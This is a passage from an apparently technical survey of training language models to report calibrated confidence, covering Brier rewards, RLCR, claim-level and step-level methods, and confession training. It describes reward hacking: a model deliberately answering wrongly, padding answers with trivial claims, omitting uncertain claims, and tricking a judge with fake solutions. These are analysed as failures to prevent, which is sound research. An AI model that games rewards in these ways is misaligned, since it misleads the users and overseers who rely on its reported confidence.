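The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the model states, and the second is smallest when *q* = *p*. For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.33 for stating 0.9 and 0.40 for stating 1. The Brier score is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its actual confidence.

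Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a claim with a 0.6 chance of being true has an expected penalty of 0.48 at a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 at a stated confidence of 1, so the model should exaggerate. The logarithmic penalty, −log *q* for a true claim and −log(1 − *q*) for a false one, is proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. When confidence in a false claim rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the Brier penalty grows from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6.

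### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. With *z* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

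*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the answer's chance of being correct. They also prove that when *q* = *p* for every answer, the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. This second result follows because the expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*. The theorem extends to other proper scoring rules only if they are bounded, which excludes the logarithmic penalty.

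Wu and colleagues derived the same reward from Kalai's confidence targets. They rescaled the payoffs so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns 2*t* − 1. Answering is still worthwhile only when *p* exceeds *t*. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence reaches the target, and every target between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it earns on average 2*q* − *q*² when its answer is right and −*q*² when it is wrong. These average payoffs are the same as *R*. A model trained on *R* therefore learns to serve users with any tolerance for error, from those who want a best guess to those who want near-certainty.

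Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups of similar confidence.

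| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | AUROC, other | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets it halved the error to 21 percentage points, which is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The gains came mainly from the reward. When the researchers asked the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty too, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 37 to 34 percentage points.

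### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

RLCR needs its correctness term. Without it, an honest model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average, and the easiest way to lose nothing is to give an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let a correct answer with confidence *c* receive a reward of *f*(*c*) and a wrong one *g*(*c*). If the rule is proper, an honest model's expected reward grows with *c* at the rate *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*). Since *f* should rise and *g* should fall as confidence increases, this difference is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that a correct answer there receives at least as much as a wrong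 one.

Under RLCR, a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one, though both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the weight of the squared error is doubled, a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1, which is less than a wrong answer earns at the same confidence. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs and measured its accuracy by difficulty.

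| Reward | Honest model's average reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | *p* | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − squared error (RLCR) | *p*² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × squared error | *p*(2*p* − 1) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − logarithmic penalty | *p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | −*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

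With the doubled penalty, the honest reward is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5, so the model gets a higher reward by deliberately failing those questions. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 0.65. As expected, the losses were proportionally greatest on hard questions, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A grant model trained with the logarithmic reward would get a higher reward by giving up on the delivery forecast, because it gets that right only 60% of the time. Scaling the logarithmic penalty to less than a fifth of its original size removed the problem in practice.

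Safe rewards can still push a model towards over- or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed a range of safe rewards that penalize these two errors to different degrees, and the trained models mostly showed the intended bias. A developer who thinks a missed error is worse for the user than an unnecessary check could choose one of the more cautious rewards. But the most cautious one cut accuracy on easy questions in one mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%, even though it gave the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

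### When confidence stays high anyway

RLCR has not worked as well for everyone. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes only lightly tuned runs with Qwen3-14B in which average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout training, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Before training, the three models it examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, including wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from what it tries, so a model that rarely states low confidence rarely finds out when doing so would have earned more reward.

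Wang and colleagues show that the amount training changes a model's tendency to state a given confidence is proportional to how often the model already states it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The few confidence values the model used most had moved closer to its average accuracy, but the model had not learned which answers were wrong. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but confidence was only 9.7% lower.

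To fix this, they first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers per question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.6. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target, but have it imitate the reasoning only from correct answers. Starting from this model improved calibration and discrimination for five kinds of confidence training.

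Other researchers reward the ranking directly. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration as the weight of the Brier term changes, and instead rewards higher confidence in partial solutions that are more likely to succeed. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards each confidence score based on how the answer compares with the model's answers to the same question and to other questions. These methods rank whole answers or partial solutions, but the grant model needs to rank the parts of a single judgment to identify the weakest one.

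### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

The simplest way to extend such rewards to parts is to score every sentence separately and average the results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained models to write a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a factual answer. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference texts and gives it a factuality score *f*, also from 0 to 10. After dividing both numbers by 10, the reward for an answer of *n* sentences is proportional to

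(1/*n*) Σᵢ (1 + [*f*ᵢ log *c*ᵢ + (1 − *f*ᵢ) log(1 − *c*ᵢ)] / *R*_max)

where *c*ᵢ is the confidence in sentence *i* and *R*_max is a constant that sets the scale. Zhang and colleagues also tried linear and quadratic versions and found that the logarithmic one calibrated the model best.

They trained a second version of the model on *preference pairs*, which train a model to make the better of two outputs more likely. Both outputs contain the same sentences, but the better one has the fact-checker's scores and the worse one has different scores chosen at random, so the model can learn only how confident to be.

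On answers about people and things that users had asked chatbots about, Llama-3-8B had a Brier score of 0.057 with the logarithmic reward and 0.060 with preference pairs. The score was 0.108 without training and 0.145 for LUQ, an established method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree. These scores compare confidence with graded factuality, so they are not comparable with scores for right-or-wrong answers. The advantage over LUQ was mostly in calibration. The rank correlation between confidence and factuality was 0.57 with the logarithmic reward, 0.60 with preference pairs and 0.57 for LUQ. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ, and its advantage in calibration carried over to two other sets of questions.

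Tan and colleagues' reasoning implies that a logarithmic reward without a correctness term should encourage sentences that the model can identify as false. Zhang and colleagues added smaller rewards for qualities such as informativeness, and saw no drop in answer length or accuracy. But a sentence can contain several claims. If "the team has run two trials and published both" gets a score of 5, the user can't tell which half to check.

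### CURE: separating claims from confidence

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, scored individual claims instead. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about a question, explain in words how sure it is of each fact, and then list its claims with a confidence for each. Every claim must make sense by itself. In one example they wrote to teach the format, the model discusses a confrontation between police and strikers in Chicago in 1886. It gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators, because sources disagree about the number, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several.

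In the first of three training stages, Llama-3.1-8B learns the format by imitating about 3,000 examples. A larger model has corrected the confidences in these examples, using a program that checks claims against retrieved evidence. Supported claims get confidences above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant to the question, verifiable and faithful to the preceding reasoning.

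The second stage trains only the confidence. For each question, the model writes four outputs, and Liu and Wang pick the one with the worst Brier score. The larger model corrects that output's confidences and the explanations for them but leaves the claims unchanged. Liu and Wang then train the model to prefer the corrected output to the original.

The third stage trains the claims. With *z*ₖ = 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the reward is

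*r* = Σₖ (*z*ₖ − 0.6)

or −1 if the output breaks the format or fails the checks from the first stage. Ordinarily, reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful output more likely. If an output with many true claims also happened to state 0.99 throughout, the model would learn to state 0.99. Liu and Wang therefore *mask* the reward, so that it affects only the words of the claims and not the confidences or the reasoning about them.

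Liu and Wang chose this indirect procedure because a single reward for both truth and calibration had failed. That reward gave each claim *z*ₖ + 1 − (*z*ₖ − *p*ₖ)² − 0.6, where *p*ₖ is the stated confidence. About 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9. Liu and Wang identify two causes. First, as the model improves, most claims are true, so high confidence is usually right and the few false claims have little influence. Giving false claims more weight helped only slightly. Second, the training method compares whole outputs that contain different claims, so differences in truth outweigh differences in calibration.

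A made-up comparison shows how large the second effect can be. One output has nine true claims and one false one, each with a stated confidence of 0.95. Another has seven true claims with confidence 1 and three false ones with confidence 0. The second output's confidences are perfect, but it earns 11.0 points and the first earns 12.1. Training would therefore favour the first output, even though its confidences give the user no way to find the false claim. The preference pairs avoid this problem because the two outputs in each pair contain the same claims.

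The table shows the results on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke false claims.

| Training after the first stage | Accuracy of claims | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| One joint reward, with more weight on false claims | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
| Reinforcement learning on confidence alone | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| Preference pairs | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
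| Preference pairs, then masked reward (CURE) | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

CURE's final answers omit claims with confidence below 0.8, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from better filtering rather than better knowledge. On another benchmark, LongFact, accuracy rose from 74.5% for the original model to 90.2%, and AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.669. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but CURE's AUROC (0.676) was slightly lower than that of the original model's word probabilities (0.691).

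This result is evidence about single claims, but an AUROC of 0.667 leaves many errors unflagged. Suppose that 156 of 1,000 claims are false and that the confidences of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. A user who checks the 200 claims with the lowest confidence would find about 57 of the false ones and miss about 99. About 70% of the claims checked would be true. These models, like the others in this section, are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

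### What the claim reward teaches a model to leave out

In CURE's third stage, each claim has a deduction of 0.6, so adding a claim that is true with probability *p* changes the expected reward by *p* − 0.6. The model should include a claim only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. The claim about two dead demonstrators, with a probability of 0.4, would lower the expected reward by 0.2, while the one about several, at 0.95, would raise it by 0.35. Without the deduction, even a claim with a 5% chance of being true would be worth including, and with a deduction of 1, no claim would be. Liu and Wang tried deductions from 0 to 1 and found that 0.6 best balanced accuracy and completeness.

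This rule suits a biography, where a doubtful detail can be left out, but it suits the grant model badly. The delivery forecast is right 60% of the time, so including it adds nothing to the model's reward on average, and for an unusually unpredictable team the model gets more reward by omitting it. Even if the model included the forecast, the filter at 0.8 would remove it from the final answer. The user would get a more accurate assessment with no sign that the verdict also depends on whether the team delivers. To let the user judge that part, a developer would have to keep the discarded claims and show them as open questions.

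### Padding with easy claims

A model can also improve its score by adding unnecessary claims. If the grant model gives only its delivery forecast, with a calibrated confidence of 0.6, its average Brier penalty is 0.24. If it adds nine claims like "the application includes a budget", each with a calibrated confidence of 0.99, the average falls to (0.24 + 9 × 0.0099)/10, or about 0.03. The added claims give no information about the team, and the reader now has to find the important flag among ten lines. LoVeC's reward is also an average over sentences, so padding would raise it too.

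Adding up the penalties instead of averaging them removes the benefit of padding, but it lets the model avoid a penalty of 0.24 by not mentioning delivery at all. CURE's reward is also a sum, but each true claim earns 0.4, so nine trivial ones earn 3.6. Its relevance check is meant to exclude true but irrelevant facts, but a remark that the budget exists could pass because it is relevant, verifiable and faithful to the reasoning. The joint reward that Liu and Wang rejected had a bigger loophole. A claim whose stated confidence matched its probability *p* of being true earned *p*² + 0.4 on average, so the model could gain 0.4 by adding a claim it knew to be false and stating a confidence of 0.

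Fixing the number of claims limits padding. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to a set number of different answers, such as three possible diagnoses for a patient, and averaged the squared error over them. On medical cases, this reduced the calibration error for the whole set from 0.13 to 0.02. On harder questions with a single right answer, the model's confidences added up to 1 even when all its answers were probably wrong, and training didn't fix this. The parts of a grant verdict can be true together, and four of them should have confidences of 0.9 or more, so a model whose confidences always added up to 1 would report confidences that are too low.

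In another approach, Wu and colleagues had a model give a confidence for each claim in a mathematics solution, then combined these into one number by taking either their product or their minimum. They rewarded that number according to whether the final answer was right, so the method needs no labels for individual claims. Adding trivial claims with a confidence of 1 doesn't raise the reward, because it changes neither the product nor the minimum. On very hard competition problems, the AUROC for individual claims rose from 0.617 to 0.741 with the product and 0.788 with the minimum.

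The claims' confidences were still far from calibrated. With the minimum, the Brier score was 0.251, no better than stating the average accuracy of 54% for every claim. The reward may be part of the cause. In the grant example, the product of the confidences should be 0.46, and a confidence of about 0.86 in every part achieves this as well as the true reliabilities do, without flagging anything. With the minimum, one part must get a low confidence, but the best value for that part is 0.46 rather than its true 0.60, and the other four can have any higher confidence without affecting the reward.

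Where labels for single parts exist, a developer could weight each part's penalty by its effect on the verdict:

penalty = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *z*ₖ)² / Σₖ *w*ₖ

If the forecast has a weight of 1 and the nine trivial claims have 0.01 each, the penalty in the padding example rises back to 0.22. Reversing a claim, as in the earlier faithfulness test, would give an estimate of its weight. But a model in training could then learn to ignore the forecast when reaching the verdict, which would reduce the forecast's weight. Weights that the funder sets in advance don't have this weakness. Neither LoVeC nor CURE uses either kind of weight, so neither tests whether weighting helps.

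Weights also can't prevent a model from making a claim so vague that it is unlikely to be wrong. Changing "two demonstrators" to "several" was good practice because the sources disagree. But the same kind of change turns "the team will publish the trial's results within three years" into "the team will make progress", which the model can state with 97% confidence but which gives the funder almost no information. The funder should therefore write the forecast question before the model answers, and the model should have to give its confidence, however low.

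## Training models to mark unreliable steps as they reason

The rewards in the last section score claims that the model has already written. A mark made during the reasoning could let someone step in before later steps build on a mistake. Theron's untrained models couldn't supply such a mark, because their stated confidence barely changed when they made an error. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The marker appears mid-reasoning, but its reward depends on the whole answer, whereas later methods use a signal for each step.

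### When marking pays

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 11,000 trivia-style prompts. The model first learned by imitation, from examples that included self-assessments during the reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being correct and the marker doesn't change it. The expected reward is 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2 without a marker and 3.5*p* with one, so marking pays when

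3.5*p* > 7*p* − 2, or *p* < 2/3.5 ≈ 0.57

The model seems to respond to this threshold. An earlier set of rewards (5, 1, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3.5, 0 and −2) made marking worthwhile only when an answer had less than a 20% chance of being correct. With those rewards, the model marked 40% of its answers, including 61% of the wrong ones. With the final rewards, it marked 57.5% of its answers, including 76% of the wrong ones, but the share of correct answers it marked also rose, from about 16% to 36%.

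The incentive to mark selectively is fairly weak. In one run, the model answered 47% of the questions correctly and its marks earned an average reward of about 1.78. Marking every answer once would have earned 1.65, and marking all the wrong answers and no others would have earned 2.36.

### What the marker caught and what the probe caught

The main results come from combining the marker with a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal state around the first marker and predicts whether the answer is wrong. The probe is meant to decide when to look up evidence. The table reports results for the marker and the probe separately on 1,100 held-out questions, of which the trained model got 653 wrong.

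| Rule for flagging an answer | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 1,100 | 59% | 100% |
| Marker alone | 649 | 77% | 76% |
| Marker and probe | about 690 | 83% | 88% |

Together, the marker and probe flagged 576 wrong answers, but only 499 wrong answers had a marker, so at least 77 were flagged without one. This is puzzling because the probe reads the model's internal state "around the first marker", which an answer without a marker doesn't have. I would treat the 88% as a result for the whole retrieval system and the 76% as the result for what the model itself wrote.

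On a wider set of six factual benchmarks, the marker alone caught 82% of wrong answers after training, up from 46%, but it also appeared on 36% of correct answers, up from 3%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, though much of this gain may come from formatting. The scoring looked for the answer on a required answer line, and only 59% of responses ended with that line before training, compared with 99.9% afterwards. If responses without the line all counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after.

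### Whether the marker lands on the faulty step

A marker earns the same reward wherever it appears. There is a 46% chance that all five parts of the grant model's verdict are correct. If the reward treats the verdict as correct only when all five are, the model should write a marker, but it earns no more for putting it next to the delivery forecast than next to the budget. If the reward applied to the forecast alone, the model would leave it unmarked, because the forecast's 60% is just above the threshold. The penalty of 0.5 for each marker after the second would also discourage the model from marking three weak parts of one verdict.

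There is limited evidence on where models place markers. Guo and colleagues show that the first marker can appear anywhere in a response and doesn't cluster at the end. This shows that the model marks during its reasoning, but random placement would produce a similar spread. The only other evidence is a few examples. In the best one, the model is asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born. It correctly names Alice Paul, writes that it couldn't find her birthplace, and places the marker at that point.

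In a less encouraging example, the model is asked which country the composer of the film *Neeya 2* is from. It names S. S. Thaman as the composer, then repeats that Thaman is Indian and adds the marker. The correct answer is Singapore. The model's mistake was naming Thaman, but it put the marker a sentence later, after the true statement that he is Indian, so a user who checked only the marked statement would find nothing wrong. In a third example, the model correctly states that England last won the World Cup in 1966, then marks a pointless doubt about the wording of the question.

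Any ability the model has to place markers well may come from the examples it imitated or from the prompt, which asks for a marker at the point where a fact is uncertain. A proper test would compare the markers with the steps that people labelled as the first error, and with markers placed at random in similar positions.

The retrieval experiment didn't test placement either, because the model finished its answer first and, if that answer was flagged, answered again from the beginning with evidence from a search. Across five benchmarks, this gave 40.9% exact answers with the marker and 41.6% with a single confidence score at the end of the answer. Guo and colleagues trained the confidence score separately with a version of the Brier reward, and it triggered searches on 48% of questions, compared with 61% for the marker. Marking during the reasoning had no advantage for deciding whether a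 whole answer needed a search.

### Labelling steps by resampling

To reward a model for marking the right steps, a developer needs step labels like those used to train process reward models. Human labels are expensive, so developers usually resample continuations from each step instead and count how often a model reaches the known answer. The strict version labels the step with the share of continuations that succeed, while the lenient version labels it correct if at least one succeeds.

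These labels can be wrong in both directions. A model may notice a bad step later and repair it, which makes the step look correct. It may also make a mistake after a good step, which makes the good step look wrong. The lenient version is especially prone to labeling bad steps as correct. If a model has a 20% chance of recovering from an error, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 83% of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues that steps labeled correct because of a few lucky continuations have the same effect in training as wrong steps mislabeled as correct.

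Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the error in such labels by comparing them with human labels on mathematics solutions. The two matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Larger models didn't help, perhaps because they are better at repairing mistakes. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 67%.

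Xie and colleagues partly fixed this by using a second model to find continuations that explicitly corrected the step, and counting those as failures. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. They then trained a process reward model and repeatedly replaced labels that conflicted strongly with its predictions. The model's average F1 on ProcessBench was 30 with the raw labels, 44 with the corrected ones and 57 after the replacements. GPT-4o scored 62 without any of this training.

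### RLCM: a gap between stronger and weaker points

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* uses fewer resources to produce its labels. Its method, RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model give its final answer immediately, four times at each point. The label is the share of these answers that are correct. Because the model can't continue reasoning, it can't repair an earlier mistake at length. The label therefore measures whether the model can answer correctly at that point, not whether its last step was valid, so a flawless first step in a ten-step proof may get a label of 0.

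A probe learns to predict these labels from the model's internal state at each cut-off point. The reward for the model is

*R* = *R*_answer + λ(*C*₊ − *C*₋)

where *R*_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. *C*₊ is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the forced answers were correct, and *C*₋ is its average confidence at the other points. With λ = 0.1, the setting in the comparison of reward variants, average confidences of 0.75 and 0.35 add 0.04 to the reward. The model earns more if its internal states make the stronger and weaker points easier for the probe to tell apart.

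A label based on four answers is noisy. If the model would answer correctly 40% of the time from some point, that point has a 52% chance of landing in the "at least half" group. A few misplaced points probably do limited harm, because the margin is an average over several points and has little weight compared with the final answer.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with RLCM and fitted a similar probe to a version trained on correctness alone. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average calibration error was 0.091 for RLCM and 0.130 for the comparison model, with almost the same accuracy (61.8% and 62.1%). Most of the benefit seems to come from scoring intermediate points at all. When the researchers compared reward variants on three benchmarks, the average calibration error was 0.25 with a Brier penalty on the final confidence, 0.11 with the same penalty at intermediate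 points, and 0.08 with the margin.

RLCM's confidence was also better calibrated than the alternatives at nearly every cut-off length. But a model can usually answer better the longer it has reasoned, so a probe could achieve a good margin just by tracking how far the reasoning has progressed. Theron had to remove a similar position effect before judging whether models noticed their errors. For the grant model, low confidence after the budget section might mean only that it hadn't yet read about the team.

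### CASPO: confidence in each step

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, avoid resampling by taking step labels from another model. Their method, CASPO, measures confidence by *entropy*, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word or word fragment. For a step of *L* such units with entropies *H*₁ to *H*_L,

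confidence = −(1/*L*) Σₗ *H*ₗ

A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model then writes its own version of the step. If the two versions match and the trained model's confidence was low, training makes that step more likely than a competing one. If the versions differ, training makes the mathematics model's step more likely than the original. The method skips correct steps in which the trained model was confident. Like CURE, it uses preference pairs, but each pair contains different steps instead of different confidence scores for the same claim.

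As written, the algorithm labels a step as wrong if it differs from the mathematics model's version, even if both are valid. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling model may share the trained model's tendencies, in which case it would label some of the same mistakes as correct.

After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's calibration error on 500 mathematics problems fell from 0.184 to 0.081, and its accuracy rose from 65% to 77%. Ordinary preference training brought the calibration error to 0.142. The change in the model's confidence on single steps was larger. Before training, average entropy was 0.38 on correct steps and 0.42 on wrong ones, so the model was about equally sure of both. After training, it was 0.22 on correct steps and 0.88 on wrong ones. Entropy separated correct steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, presumably after training, since the gap before was so small.

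If this result holds up, it is the best evidence in this section that training can tie a model's confidence to the correctness of single steps. The untrained reasoning models, by contrast, often had higher word probabilities on wrong steps. My main doubt is that the same mathematics model may also have judged the test steps, in which case the 0.86 might partly reflect how well the trained model had learned to predict that judge. Testing against human labels, such as those in ProcessBench, would settle the question.

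### A gate that accepts or rejects each step

In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act on its judgment of each step. After the model writes a step, a small trained add-on to the same model, called the *gate*, scores it. If the score is high enough, the step stays. Otherwise, a program deletes it and the model tries again from the same place. The model can retry up to eight times per step, with at most 12 rejections per solution.

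The labels come from resampled continuations, and Xiong and colleagues give a useful account of how little these reveal about one step. They call the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point its *recoverability*. A single step usually changes it only slightly. To detect a change of size δ around a success rate μ with 80% power, the number of continuations needed at each of the two points is about

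*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² μ(1 − μ)/δ²

Detecting a drop from about 52% to 47% takes nearly 1,600 continuations. A more practical 16 continuations could resolve only 2% to 24% of the changes between neighbouring steps, depending on the model. In one solution by Qwen3-14B, recoverability fell from 0.89 to 0.19, though no single drop was large enough to detect.

They therefore compare each point with the start of the solution. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time from the beginning, the barrier is 30% lower, at 63%. A step gets a label only if recoverability after it differs from the barrier by more than one standard error, which is a loose standard. The first step that falls below the barrier by this margin is labelled "reject", and earlier steps that are above it by this margin are labelled "accept". Steps after the rejected one get no label, because any problem with them may come from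 the rejected step.

The gate learns from these labels and from pairs of alternative steps at the same point in a solution, one acceptable and one not. Without the pairs, the gate could score well by recognising hard problems or late steps. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the gate according to whether the final answers are correct. With Qwen3-14B, the full method reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 60.0% without reinforcement learning and 58.5% without the pairs. Accuracy was 57.1% when the researchers labelled every step below the barrier as bad.

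| Model | One attempt | Random rejection | Trained gate | Text generated with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 1.21 times as much |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 1.40 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 1.28 times |

These are averages over five sets of competition problems. The comparison with random rejection shows that the gains don't come only from trying again, so the gate must be picking out steps worth replacing. A majority vote over eight full solutions scored between 2 points lower and 4 points higher than the gate, and used seven to eight times as much compute as one attempt.

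The labels are less useful for showing a person where the mistake is. The step that crosses the barrier may be the last of several that each did a little damage, so the original error could be earlier. The steps are also long, up to 2,048 word fragments, or well over a thousand words. When Xiong and colleagues shortened them to 512 or 256 fragments, accuracy fell to about 54%, no better than one attempt without a gate.

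### Marks for a retry and marks for a person

A mark that makes the model try again can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. The gate rejected 21% of Qwen3-14B's steps, but in a separate sample only about 11% were clearly worse than the best alternative, so many of the rejected steps were probably acceptable. Retrying them added little time, since the whole procedure took 16% longer than a single attempt. If each rejection were flagged to a person instead, that person would get about two flags per problem, and perhaps half would be unnecessary.

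A developer can allow for this in the reward. If a needless mark lowers the reward by *a* and a missed error lowers it by *b*, marking a step earns more reward on average when the chance that the step is correct is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). Guo and colleagues' rewards have *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2. A developer who doubles *a* to 3, because a person's time is worth more than a search, lowers the threshold from 57% to 40%.

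A retry also removes the rejected step from the solution, and the gate produces only a score, so the reader sees no trace of the step. Chen and colleagues similarly use confidence to abandon weak lines of reasoning, which raised their Qwen2.5-Math-7B model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.8% to 52.7%. Meanwhile, phrases such as "wait", which had signalled that a model was checking itself, became rarer or levelled off during training. A reader needs to see the doubtful step, what is doubtful about it, and which later steps depend on it.

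Retrying works best for errors that a model makes on some attempts but not others. Xiong and colleagues' procedure produces no labels for a problem that the model never solves in its trial continuations. The gate therefore gets no examples of mistakes that the model makes every time, such as trusting every team from a famous university, even though those mistakes most need human review.

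## Training an honest account after the answer

When a model silently retries a doubtful step, the reader doesn't learn what was wrong with it. The model could instead finish its answer and then report the answer's faults, and a developer could reward that report for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls such reports *confessions* and describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model it has since replaced, to write them.

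### How confessions work

The model first answers the user, and the usual reward covers correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. A message from the developer then prompts the model to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction and objective, stated or implied, that the answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score is used only to train the report, so admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer.

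In OpenAI's example, a user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences but gets the word counts wrong. In its confession, the model then reports that the letter's content met the request but the word counts did not.

A confession is therefore already divided into parts, but each part covers an instruction the model was supposed to follow, rather than a judgment it could get wrong. The grant model's confession could list the budget check and the delivery forecast as separate objectives. OpenAI's tests are narrower and mostly check whether the model admits to one particular kind of misbehaviour.

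### When admitting a fault pays

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep whatever it gained by misbehaving. They argue that admitting the misbehavior is usually the easiest way to earn that reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge into accepting a fake solution. Tricking the judge earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model can show how it tricked the judge. Even if the judge scoring the confession believes half of all false denials, admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as that judge accepts more than half of all true admissions. The judge should be able to do this because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible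 fault.

The argument assumes that the model has detected the fault. Suppose instead that it assigns probability *p* to a part being wrong. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that the judge accepts 90% of true admissions, 30% of false admissions, 90% of true denials and 50% of false denials. Admitting a fault then has a 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) chance of acceptance, and denying it has a 0.5*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) chance, so admission is more likely to be accepted only when *p* is above 0.6. The delivery forecast has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, so the model has a better chance of acceptance if it reports that it met that objective. It could still mention the forecast under uncertainties, which makes that part of the confession more useful to a funder.

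Separate rewards also don't fully isolate the answer from the report, because the same model writes both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that honesty training could still make the answers worse. Its method puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that the developer switches off while the model answers, so training the reporter can't change the answers.

### What the tests found

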